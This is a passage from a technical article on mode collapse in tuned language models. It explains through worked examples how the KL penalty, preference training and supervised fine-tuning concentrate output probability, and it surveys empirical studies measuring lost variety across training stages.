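The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to statistical physics and to work on control theory in the 2000s, and finds that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues contributed a Bayesian interpretation. Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by the strength of the evidence for each possibility, then rescales. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior. On this interpretation, RLHF updates the base model's distribution over responses,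 and the KL penalty lets a tuned model keep the fluency and variety of the original.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to make a stronger claim, that the penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof is that exp(r(y)/β) is never zero, so every response the base model could write keeps some probability. The algebra is correct, but that probability can be far too small for the response to appear in practice.

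### Two worked examples

RLHF usually turns comparisons into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two responses' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the reward gap is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. If the base model gives each response a probability of 50% and β is 0.1, the optimal tuned model multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by exp(0.41/0.1), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. It gives A about 98% of the time and B about 2%.

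The exponent, 1/β, behaves like a number of rounds of selection. If the base model writes many responses, raters keep 60% of the As and 40% of the Bs, and a new model learns to reproduce what is left, then A has 60% of the total after one round and 98% after ten. A β of 0.1 has the same effect as ten rounds.

The table shows A's final share for other majorities and other values of β, again starting from an even split.

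| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost exactly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost exactly 100% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the two right-hand columns are the realistic ones.

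The same thing can happen when raters have no preference. Suppose a model has to pick one of ten numbers and the base model gives each of them 10%. A reward model fitted to a limited set of comparisons still won't score them all exactly the same. If it gives one number a reward 0.5 higher than the others, then at a β of 0.1 that number's probability relative to each of the others is multiplied by exp(5), about 148. It ends up with 94%, the other nine share the remaining 6%, and the entropy falls from 3.3 bits to 0.5.

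If the ten rewards were equal, every probability would be multiplied by the same factor, which would cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. Each number would keep its 10%, however small β was. In this account, concentration always comes from differences in reward, and a smaller β only means that a smaller difference is enough.

### Why the penalty doesn't protect variety

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the optimum to criticize the whole method. They compare two responses directly, which removes Z from the calculation:

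log(π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)) = log(π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the base model finds two responses equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities after training grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The optimum then effectively has a single peak, and a perfect optimizer with unlimited data and compute would find it.

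The equation also shows how β balances reward against likelihood under the starting model. In a small simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one response had a reward of 1.0, and another had a reward of 0.75 but was about 6.7 times as likely at the start. According to the equation, the two should be equally likely after training only when β is about 0.13. The trained model preferred the lower-reward response when β was 0.15 and the higher-reward one when β was 0.10.

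Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, while Korbak and colleagues credit it with preserving variety. Both describe the same formula. The penalty combines a bonus for high entropy with a deduction for text to which the base model assigns low probability, and a single number, β, weights both. With β at 1 and an even base distribution, the tuned model gives answers in the same proportions as raters prefer them, as the first column of the table shows. But a β of 1 also keeps the model very close to its starting point. If the base model gives a good answer 1% of the time and a bad one 99% of the time, and 99% of raters prefer the good one, the optimally tuned model gives each answer half the time. Developers need a smaller β to make the good answer reliable, but that also lowers the bonus for entropy. Slocum and colleagues propose separate weights for the two parts.

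This seems a fairer description than saying that the penalty causes collapse. The penalty opposes collapse, but only weakly at the strengths developers choose.

Slocum and colleagues focus mostly on cases in which the minority answer is valuable. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use one technique and 40% use another. By the arithmetic above, a tuned model would use the first technique about 98 times in 100, so asking it for many attempts would help little when only the second technique works. They also give an example with two synonyms, between which a rater has no strong preference, and expect the tuned model to choose one nearly all the time. This is true only if raters slightly prefer one word and β is very small. If they have no preference, the tuned model keeps the base model's mixture of the two.

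They accept that amplifying a majority is sometimes right. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they trained on, and much of that disagreement is probably error. If two in three raters correctly choose the accurate answer, few users would want the model to give the inaccurate one a third of the time.

The penalty protects some kinds of variety much better than others. If a model always writes responses of a kind that the base model produces with probability q, its penalty is at least β times log(1/q). In the made-up example of the last section, the base model wrote stories with 600 bits of entropy and eight equally likely kinds of ending. At a β of 0.1, the penalty for writing one typical story word for word every time would be about 42 units of reward, far more than any plausible preference between stories. The penalty for ending every story with a wedding party would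 be only 0.2. If wedding endings had a reward just 0.5 higher than the rest, about 95% of the optimal model's stories would end that way. The wording before the ending could stay as varied as before, which is the pattern in Christiano's anecdote.

The percentages in these examples describe the optimum, but developers stop training well before a model reaches it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point, and says the exact Bayesian result probably doesn't hold for models trained that way. The optimum therefore shows the direction in which training pushes a model, but can't be used to predict how concentrated a particular model will be.

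The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives another explanation, in terms of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the model's divergence from π\*, averaged over the model's own responses, so leaving out a whole region of π\* increases the divergence only a little. Textbooks call this direction of the divergence "reverse KL" and describe it as mode-seeking. Supervised training minimizes the opposite direction, forward KL, which penalizes every omission. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also call reverse KL mode-seeking and suggest other divergences to remedy the loss of variety in RLVR.

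GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models that are too simple to fit their target. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks can only cover one peak or straddle both. A language model can represent any number of peaks, so fully minimizing either divergence produces π\*, and the number of peaks in the result depends on π\*. They also derived the optimum when the penalty uses forward KL. Its formula is different, but equally rewarded answers again keep their relative probabilities. Their argument about the optimum is convincing, but the direction of the divergence could still matter earlier in training.

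### Collapse when the rewards are equal

Equal rewards are normal in RLVR, where a program gives every correct answer a 1 and every wrong answer a 0. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this case by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They tried a range of β values and several random seeds. With the ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already favoured.

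They present this as support for their theory, but the formula doesn't fully account for it. When the two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio between them. If the base model wrote 1 twice as often as 2, so would a perfectly trained model. A base model that already wrote 1 almost every time could explain the runs that settled on 1. But no optimum with equal rewards explains a run that settled on 2, so something must have happened during training that the optimum doesn't describe.

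In January 2026 Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation based on the path of training. They consider the simplest possible learner, which chooses between a fixed set of outcomes and takes small steps in the direction that most increases its average reward (its "expected return"). Call an outcome's advantage a the difference between its reward and the learner's current average. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes at the rate

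pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

Training multiplies each outcome's advantage by its current probability, because the learner gets feedback on an outcome only when it produces that outcome. A slightly more probable outcome therefore receives larger updates, which make it more probable still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when the objective is average reward alone, and that it can happen even when rewards are equal.

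The claim about equal rewards holds for tied best answers as long as the learner still sometimes gives worse ones. If every possible outcome has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. Suppose a model starts by answering 1 with a probability of 30%, 2 with a probability of 20%, and something malformed the other half of the time. If it follows the equation until only 1% of its answers are malformed, it will answer 1 about 82% of the time and 2 about 17% of the time. As the model learns to avoid malformed answers, the ratio of 1s to 2s grows from 3:2 to nearly 5:1, although both have the same reward throughout. The drift slows down as the malformed answers disappear.

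In the KL account, β and the rewards determine a fixed distribution in which tied answers keep their original ratio. In the account by Sinha and colleagues, the pressure comes from maximizing average reward, and the penalty "merely opposes this pressure". The two accounts are compatible, because once a penalty is added, the optimum is π\* again, and with enough training the ratio should return to 3 to 2. But at a β of 0.001, the penalty for a ratio of 5 to 1 instead of 3 to 2 is only about 0.0001 units of reward, so the pull back is extremely weak and training would probably end before the ratio recovered. Random sampling can also put the less likely answer ahead early on, which would explain a run that settles on 2.

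Sinha and colleagues found a similar result outside language. They trained a learner to move around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding areas. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, but the learner still put most of its probability in one area. When they divided the reward for each outcome by how often the learner reached it, the learner covered all four areas.

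### Raters who like familiar text

Exact ties are probably rare in preference training anyway. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically prefer typical text, even when an unusual response is just as good. They base this on psychology experiments in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged statements to be truer when they were easier to process.

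They represent the bias by adding a term to the reward, α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the base model. The base model has learned to predict a huge amount of human writing, so its probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a response is. Substituted into the formula for the optimum, the extra term multiplies each response's probability by π₀(y) to the power α/β. The result is proportional to

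π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward/β).

Among responses of equal true merit, the last factor cancels and the optimum is the base distribution raised to a power greater than one, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2, and the four probabilities in the first section's storm and barn example change to those in the column for a temperature of 0.5. Typicality bias therefore shifts probability among these responses towards the ones the base model was already most likely to give.

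Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 when they measured typicality with one large base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

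The α of 0.57 can't go directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token is equivalent to an α of 0.0057 for the whole response. With a β of 0.1, that gives a power of about 1.06. Using 0.57 directly would give a power of 6.7, equivalent to a temperature of about 0.15, which would leave very little variety. A power only slightly above 1 can still matter over a long response, because it multiplies large differences in log probability. Even so, the data support the direction of the bias much better than any particular strength. Zhang and colleagues matched responses on correctness, but the more typical ones may still have been better in other ways, such as clarity.

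If the bias is real, collecting more comparisons would not remove it, though it would shrink the chance gap in the example of the ten numbers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model that captured raters' preferences perfectly would also reproduce their taste for conventional text.

### Concentration without a reward

None of these mechanisms can have acted directly on text-davinci-002, since OpenAI tuned it without reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning can concentrate probability in a simpler way. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which the training data contain one target response for each prompt. The log loss is then lowest when the model gives that response a probability of one.

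This is consistent with the earlier point that log loss preserves uncertainty, because the model matches the spread of its training data and here the data have no spread. A model trained on random numbers written down by a thousand people would learn to vary its answers, but if the dataset contains the request only once, with 97 as the reply, the best policy on that dataset is to say 97 every time. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has asked what a labeler should write when a prompt requests a random number from 1 to 10, and observed that the same problem arises subtly for every prompt without a unique answer.

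Several passes over a small dataset make this worse. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper reports that the supervised models were already overfitting after one pass, measured by log loss on held-out examples. OpenAI kept training them because people kept preferring the results.

How much training concentrates probability depends on how narrow its targets are. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that SFT has no built-in tendency towards collapse. A model's outputs can be more or less varied than the target text, depending on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can bring them closer to the target's level of variety in either case.

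FeedME, the method used to train text-davinci-002, used human ratings to select its training targets. This corresponds to one round of selection in the first worked example, or a β of 1, so FeedME should amplify a majority far less than RLHF does.

### Christiano's two explanations

Paul Christiano, the source of the wedding-party story, suggested two explanations in 2022, when he and janus still thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. He began by defending some of the behaviour. If a model assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true, its developers want it to answer "Probably" in every conversation, rather than "Yes" in 80% of them and "No" in the rest.

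Christiano thought that RLHF handles requests for random numbers and story ideas badly because the reward model scores one response at a time. People want varied answers across many conversations, but a score for one answer can't depend on the others. If 97 has even a slightly higher reward than 41, a model that always says 97 gets a higher average reward than one that picks evenly between the two, and only the KL penalty counteracts this.

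He added that the model would still learn to randomize in the limit, as the rewards of equally good answers became equal, but that this might take orders of magnitude more labels. A rough calculation supports this. When raters are indifferent between two answers, the standard error of the estimated reward gap after n comparisons is about 2/√n. Sixteen comparisons give an error of 0.5, as large as the gap that gave one number a 94% probability. With 2,500 comparisons, the error falls to 0.04, which at a β of 0.1 typically changes the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of no more than about 1.5. Keeping the ratio within the same limit at a β of 0.01 would take 250,000. A reward model can learn from similar comparisons, so it doesn't need this many for every pair, but it would have to learn very precisely that the numbers are interchangeable.

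Researchers have since tried rewards that do depend on the other responses. In *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), for example, the model writes six responses to a prompt, and each one that is good enough earns a bonus that grows with its difference in meaning from the most similar of the other five. A model that gives the same answer six times earns no bonus.

To explain the repetitive 4chan greentexts that puzzled janus, Christiano also suggested that a model may simply learn to give its most likely answer wherever it can, since that answer is the most likely to be correct. He compared this to scaling up all the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 5 has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.2. Such a general change would affect greentexts even if the training data contained none. Christiano said that tuning obviously does something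 more sophisticated too, because the tuned models avoided some of the problems that base models have at temperature zero.

### What the favourite numbers rule out

Scaling up the logits, like lowering the temperature, never changes the ranking of answers by probability. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 usually chose 97, while the base models leaned towards 42, so scaling alone cannot explain the difference.

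Typicality bias can't explain the change in order either. When all answers are equally good, as they are for a random number, the bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which preserves their order. It therefore can't put 97 ahead of 42 if the base model ranks 42 higher.

Janus's experiments with temperature are also evidence against pure scaling. If tuning had multiplied all the logits by some factor, sampling at a temperature equal to that factor would reproduce the base model exactly. At 1.4, text-davinci-002 still gave its usual reply about bugs. At 1.9, its text soon became nonsense, but it followed the same template until then. A base model at temperature 1 does neither, so no single factor seems to undo the tuning.

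The greentexts fit Christiano's idea better, because the narrator's departure was already one of davinci's most likely continuations, and scaling up the logits would have made it more common. Scaling may therefore fairly describe how tuning changed the responses to some prompts, even though it doesn't fit the numbers.

Differences in reward can change how the answers rank by probability. Under RLHF with a β of 0.1, raising the probability of 97 from 1% to 50% takes a reward gap of only 0.46, equivalent to 61% of raters preferring 97. With a β of 0.01, 51% would be enough. A chance error in a reward model could easily be that large, so a strange favourite number would be unsurprising in an RLHF model. The explanation for text-davinci-002, however, has to come from the examples OpenAI trained it on.

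## How much output variety is lost, and at which training stage

Since 2023, researchers have sampled many responses to the same prompts from models at different stages of training to measure how much variety the models lose during SFT and how much during preference training.

### How researchers measure variety

Variety in short answers can be measured by counting the distinct ones. In 100 attempts to name a shade of blue, for example, the tuned model Qwen3-8B gave about 18 different answers, according to figures in *Forty Shades of Blue*. Longer responses need another measure because two stories or essays almost never match word for word.

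One way to measure variety is to count the different sequences of one to five consecutive words in a set of responses. Longer texts repeat more sequences by chance, so the usual version divides the count by the number expected from randomly drawn words. This measures only wording, so "The committee rejected the plan" and "Board members voted the proposal down" count as almost entirely different, although they report the same event. The count also drops when a model repeats itself within a single response, even if its responses are unlike each other.

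Researchers can also compare embeddings, as Gwern suggested in 2023. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of responses, so a score of 0 means the responses are all the same. But embeddings also reflect topic, vocabulary and format, which answers to the same question tend to share even when their conclusions differ. Some studies therefore use a separate model to judge whether the responses in each pair imply or contradict each other.

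The Vendi score turns the similarities into an effective number of different responses. Researchers put the similarities of all pairs into a square table, divide each entry by the number of responses, and find the table's eigenvalues, which add up to one. The score is the exponential of the entropy of those eigenvalues. A set of sixteen responses scores 1 if they are all identical, 2 if eight are copies of one story and eight are copies of an unrelated story, and 16 if all are completely unrelated.

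The phrase "effective number" can mislead, though. Sixteen mild variations on one idea, with a similarity of 0.88 for every pair, score about 1.9, which is almost the same as the score for the two unrelated stories. The average embedding distance does distinguish the two cases, at 0.12 for the variations and 0.53 for the stories.

None of these measures takes quality into account. A model that wrote sixteen kinds of nonsense would do very well on most of them.

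### SFT compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF. They trained two versions of LLaMA 7B, a small base model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts, the task on which OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer had gone wrong in 2020. They trained the first with SFT on about 120,000 posts and their summaries, then trained it further using RLHF with a β of 0.05 to produce the second. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from each version at temperature 1.

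RLHF made the summaries of a given post much less varied, both in wording and by embedding distance, but made no meaningful difference to how often they contradicted each other. When Kirk and colleagues compared one summary from each post, they found that RLHF also made summaries of different posts more alike, though by a much smaller margin. They regard this similarity across posts as the first rigorous evidence that an RLHF model drifts towards one kind of text whatever the prompt, as janus had suggested.

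They also sampled 16 summaries of each post from the SFT model and kept only the one with the highest reward. Across posts, these summaries were at least as varied in wording and embedding distance as the SFT model's ordinary ones. So the reward model's preferences alone don't explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts were alike. However, choosing the best of 16 is fairly mild selection, and a full RLHF run can push much further toward high-reward summaries.

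Raising β made the summaries worse, as expected, but it also made summaries of the same post less varied. According to the formula for the optimum, a larger β should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model, so the formula can't fully explain the loss of variety in these runs.

The loss of variety also came with a gain in quality. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the RLHF model's summaries beat the SFT model's, including on news articles, which were in neither model's training data.

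The experiment's main results compare the tuned models only with each other, so they don't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. Also, when Kirk and colleagues tested models that follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the measures are at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence, and they warn that RLHF models write longer responses, which distorts the scores. Another possible reason is that the SFT model's outputs may have lacked variety from the start, because it had learned from the outputs of text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF.

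### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, repeated the random-number test on models that anyone can download. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions. Three come from successive stages of the open Tulu 3 recipe: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, and the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth is Meta's own Llama-Instruct.

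Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 usable answers. The base models were not perfectly uniform, but the tuned models were at least roughly ten times further from uniform by a standard statistical measure. Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. The SFT model was the closest to uniform of the tuned models. Every 70-billion-parameter model was further from uniform than its smaller counterpart.

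The base models' most common number was also 7, though it was much less dominant. By contrast, text-davinci-002's most common number, 97, was not the most common for OpenAI's base models. For Llama, a general sharpening of the probabilities or a bias towards typical answers could explain why 7 was the most common. But sharpening is not the whole explanation. West and Potts raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's, and the numbers were still further from uniform than the base model's. Much of the extra probability had gone to tokens that weren't valid answers. Janus had met the same problem at high temperatures in 2022.

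When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, they all used the numbers more evenly. Three of the four large tuned models used them more evenly than the base model did, largely by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 sequences of ten independent draws from eleven numbers has no repeats, but zero was the most common number of repeats for every tuned model. The base models most often had three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

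West and Potts also had the models play games in which being predictable is a disadvantage. In Rock Paper Scissors, the opponent was a program that could read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beats the most likely one. In Hide & Seek, the program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds each 70-billion-parameter model won minus the percentage it lost.

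| Model | Rock Paper Scissors | Hide & Seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Most of the loss occurred in the first two stages, SFT and DPO. In Hide & Seek, SFT caused a drop of 45 points and DPO a further 36. In Rock Paper Scissors, the drop from DPO was about twice as large as the drop from SFT. The final reinforcement learning stage made little difference in either game.

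The poetry test was much smaller, with five four-line poems per model on each of four topics. People compared poems from the large base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tulu model. All five of Llama-Instruct's poems about sleep begin with "Softly". A base-model poem won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), which fits the idea that raters reward familiar text.

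Some of the gap between base and tuned models in all these tests may come from the prompts. The tuned models got their usual chat format and the base models got a bare instruction, sometimes with slightly different wording. Format can matter a lot, since text-davinci-002's random numbers were much more evenly distributed inside a Python session than in a chat.

### Sameness within and between models

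In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how much responses vary in models people actually use. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 for testing. They ran more than 70 models on these, reporting 25 in detail, and sampled 50 responses to each request at temperature 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8.

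Different models also gave similar answers. The average similarity between two models' responses to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same one: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Jiang and colleagues conclude that combining several models may add less variety than one would hope.

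A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection have a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answer different requests, and Jiang and colleagues describe this figure as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs were above 0.8. Answering the same request therefore accounts for a good part of the measured similarity, but not all of it, because pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

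The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional plot of the responses from 25 models shows two main groups, one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Jiang and colleagues also shared responses from 43 models with them, and the river appeared in 90.2% of these and weaving in 3.3%.

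The correction makes this example more extreme, since one dominant metaphor with many rare ones is less varied than two large groups. But Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, such as love, travel and the Internet, and the metaphors for most of them were more varied than those for time. Neither study asked people to write metaphors, so we don't know how often a thousand human writers would choose the river.

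*Artificial Hivemind* shows that the models people use repeat themselves and each other, but its main results don't compare these models with their base models, so they don't show what training removes. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' outputs as possible reasons for the similarity between models, and neither requires preference training.

### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

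Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the loss stage by stage. They used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers released its training data and a copy of the model after each stage. Such a copy is called a checkpoint. The 13 checkpoints consist of the base model and the stages of three lines of training:

- Think is a reasoning model. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples of step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
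- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT started from the Think model after SFT, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. DPO and RLVR followed here too.
- RL-Zero is a set of six models that went through reinforcement learning straight from the base model, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

Karouzos and colleagues tested all the models on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, and sampled 16 responses to each prompt. They removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring variety, so the results cover only final answers. They sampled at temperature 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1.0, so its output is probably more varied in ordinary use than their figures suggest.

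The table gives the change at each stage in average embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is the net effect of two rounds of SFT. The first removed 62% of the base model's variety, as the Think line shows. The second used the same loss function on broader data and brought back 24 percentage points. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the recovery mostly to the wider range of sources, but they note that retraining a collapsed model may have effects of its own.

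The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct line, DPO cut the embedding distance between one-sentence news summaries from 0.282 to 0.083. On school mathematics problems, it raised the distance from 0.105 to 0.141, and the reinforcement learning stage then lowered it to 0.078. For stories, where variety matters most to readers, SFT caused most of the loss even in this line. The distance fell from 0.540 in the base model to 0.276 after SFT, 0.225 after DPO and 0.202 in the final model.

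The wording often became more varied as the meanings narrowed. For stories by the Think model, the score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Gwern had warned that a measure of token entropy could miss this kind of loss. Part of the rise may be because base models often fall into loops at low temperatures, which lowers their score for distinct sequences.

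Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. The tuned models' average embedding distance was between 0.11 and 0.12. As the earlier example showed, sixteen mild variations on a single idea at that distance would score about 1.9, so a score of 1.8 doesn't mean that the models had about two ideas per prompt.

RL-Zero's 93% is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves variety, because these models also learned much less. They solved between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's and, according to a judge model, no better. None of the rewards was for writing stories, so training put little pressure on the stories to change. The rewards came from checks on the task rather than from a reward model fitted to human preferences, so the result doesn't show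 what RLHF would do to a base model.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models skip their reasoning and report that this recovered no variety. That conclusion holds for stories, contested questions and mathematics, where there was little or no recovery, but their figures for summaries don't support so strong a claim. Without reasoning, the distance between the final Think model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The quality of the summaries also dropped sharply, so the extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries.

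### Which method is to blame

Earlier studies disagreed about which training stage reduces output variety. Those cited by Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to DPO in narrative writing, the reward-based step in creative tasks, and SFT in reasoning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the answer also depends on the measure, because SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the spread of next-token probabilities than on the variety of finished outputs.

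Some of the disagreement arises because a training stage can only remove variety that is still there. Think had 38% of its variety left when DPO began, and DPO removed about a tenth of that. Instruct had 62% left, and DPO removed more than a third of that. The difference is largely due to what SFT had already done. Kirk and colleagues saw a large drop from RLHF, but they started from an SFT model that still wrote varied summaries. If they had started from a model like Think after SFT, they might have seen almost no drop.

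Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data, more than the method, determine at which stage variety is lost. Their comparison supports this but doesn't prove it, because Think and Instruct differ in their starting points as well as their data, and both belong to one family of small models. The two lines end up with similar amounts of their variety left, 38% and 34%, so the data seem to have affected the timing of the loss much more than its size.

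Still, the largest single drop in variety in the study came from SFT, which used the ordinary next-token loss and no reward. That makes the mode collapse in text-davinci-002 less puzzling, since OpenAI's FeedME method was also SFT on model outputs. A model trained on the outputs of two teachers should be about as varied as the two combined. The teachers here, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had both been through reinforcement learning, so some of the apparent effect of SFT may come from variety they had already lost.

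Preference training is therefore one cause of the loss, often a large one, but not the only one. The clearest evidence of its effect is the drop from SFT to RLHF in Kirk and colleagues' summaries, the drop from SFT to DPO in West and Potts's games, and Instruct's 23-point drop after DPO. In all three cases, the model still had a good deal of variety after SFT.

### Wrong answers and longer answers

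Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and losing those isn't collapse. The Olmo base model gets 56% of the school mathematics problems right at the first attempt, so about seven of sixteen answers to a typical problem are wrong, often in different ways, which makes the set look varied. A model that is right 93% of the time will look less varied even if it can solve each problem in just as many ways.

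To separate real narrowing from the removal of wrong answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, on the six tasks where a program can check them. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In mathematics, between 57% and 64% remained. On two sets of programming problems, 38% and less than 10% remained, so most of the loss there came from removing wrong answers.

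Losing variety makes it less useful to sample many answers and take the most frequent one, a common way to improve accuracy. On school mathematics, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think had little room left to improve, and its sixteen answers were also nearly the same. On questions about common misconceptions, taking the majority answer made every model less accurate, because that answer tended to be the misconception.

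This method can't be applied to stories because they have no correct answer. A judge model chose the stories from Think and Instruct over the base model's more than 97% of the time, while the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. That helps someone who wants one good story, but it may not help a teacher who wants thirty different ones for a class.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure the share of a model's outputs that are both valid and different in meaning from the others. By this standard, preference-tuned models can be more varied than models without preference training. This can be true of the same outputs that show the narrowing Karouzos and colleagues found among correct answers. Suppose a base model writes ten different programs, of which three work, while nine of a tuned model's ten programs work but follow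 only four different approaches. Shypula and colleagues' measure would favour the tuned model because it offers four working approaches, one more than the base model. The average distance between correct answers would favour the base model because its working programs all differ from one another, while many of the tuned model's are near copies.

Another objection, which Lake, Choi and Durrett argued in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2025), is that a tuned model often puts into one long answer what a base model would spread over several. If asked why the Roman Empire fell, a base model might give invasions as the cause in one sample and inflation in the next, while a tuned model might list six causes every time. The tuned model would score very low for variety because its responses would be nearly identical, but a user who asks only once would learn more from it.

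Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses to a request for a metaphor about time. In 132 of them, the model offered several metaphors to choose from instead of one. The responses compared time to 37 different things in total, but 26 of these appeared only in such lists. When a model gave only one metaphor, it was the river 85% of the time. The models could still produce varied metaphors, but the variety had moved from between responses to within some of them. Variety within a response is less useful for stories and poems, because readers don't usually want several plots blended into one.

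### Models that are too varied

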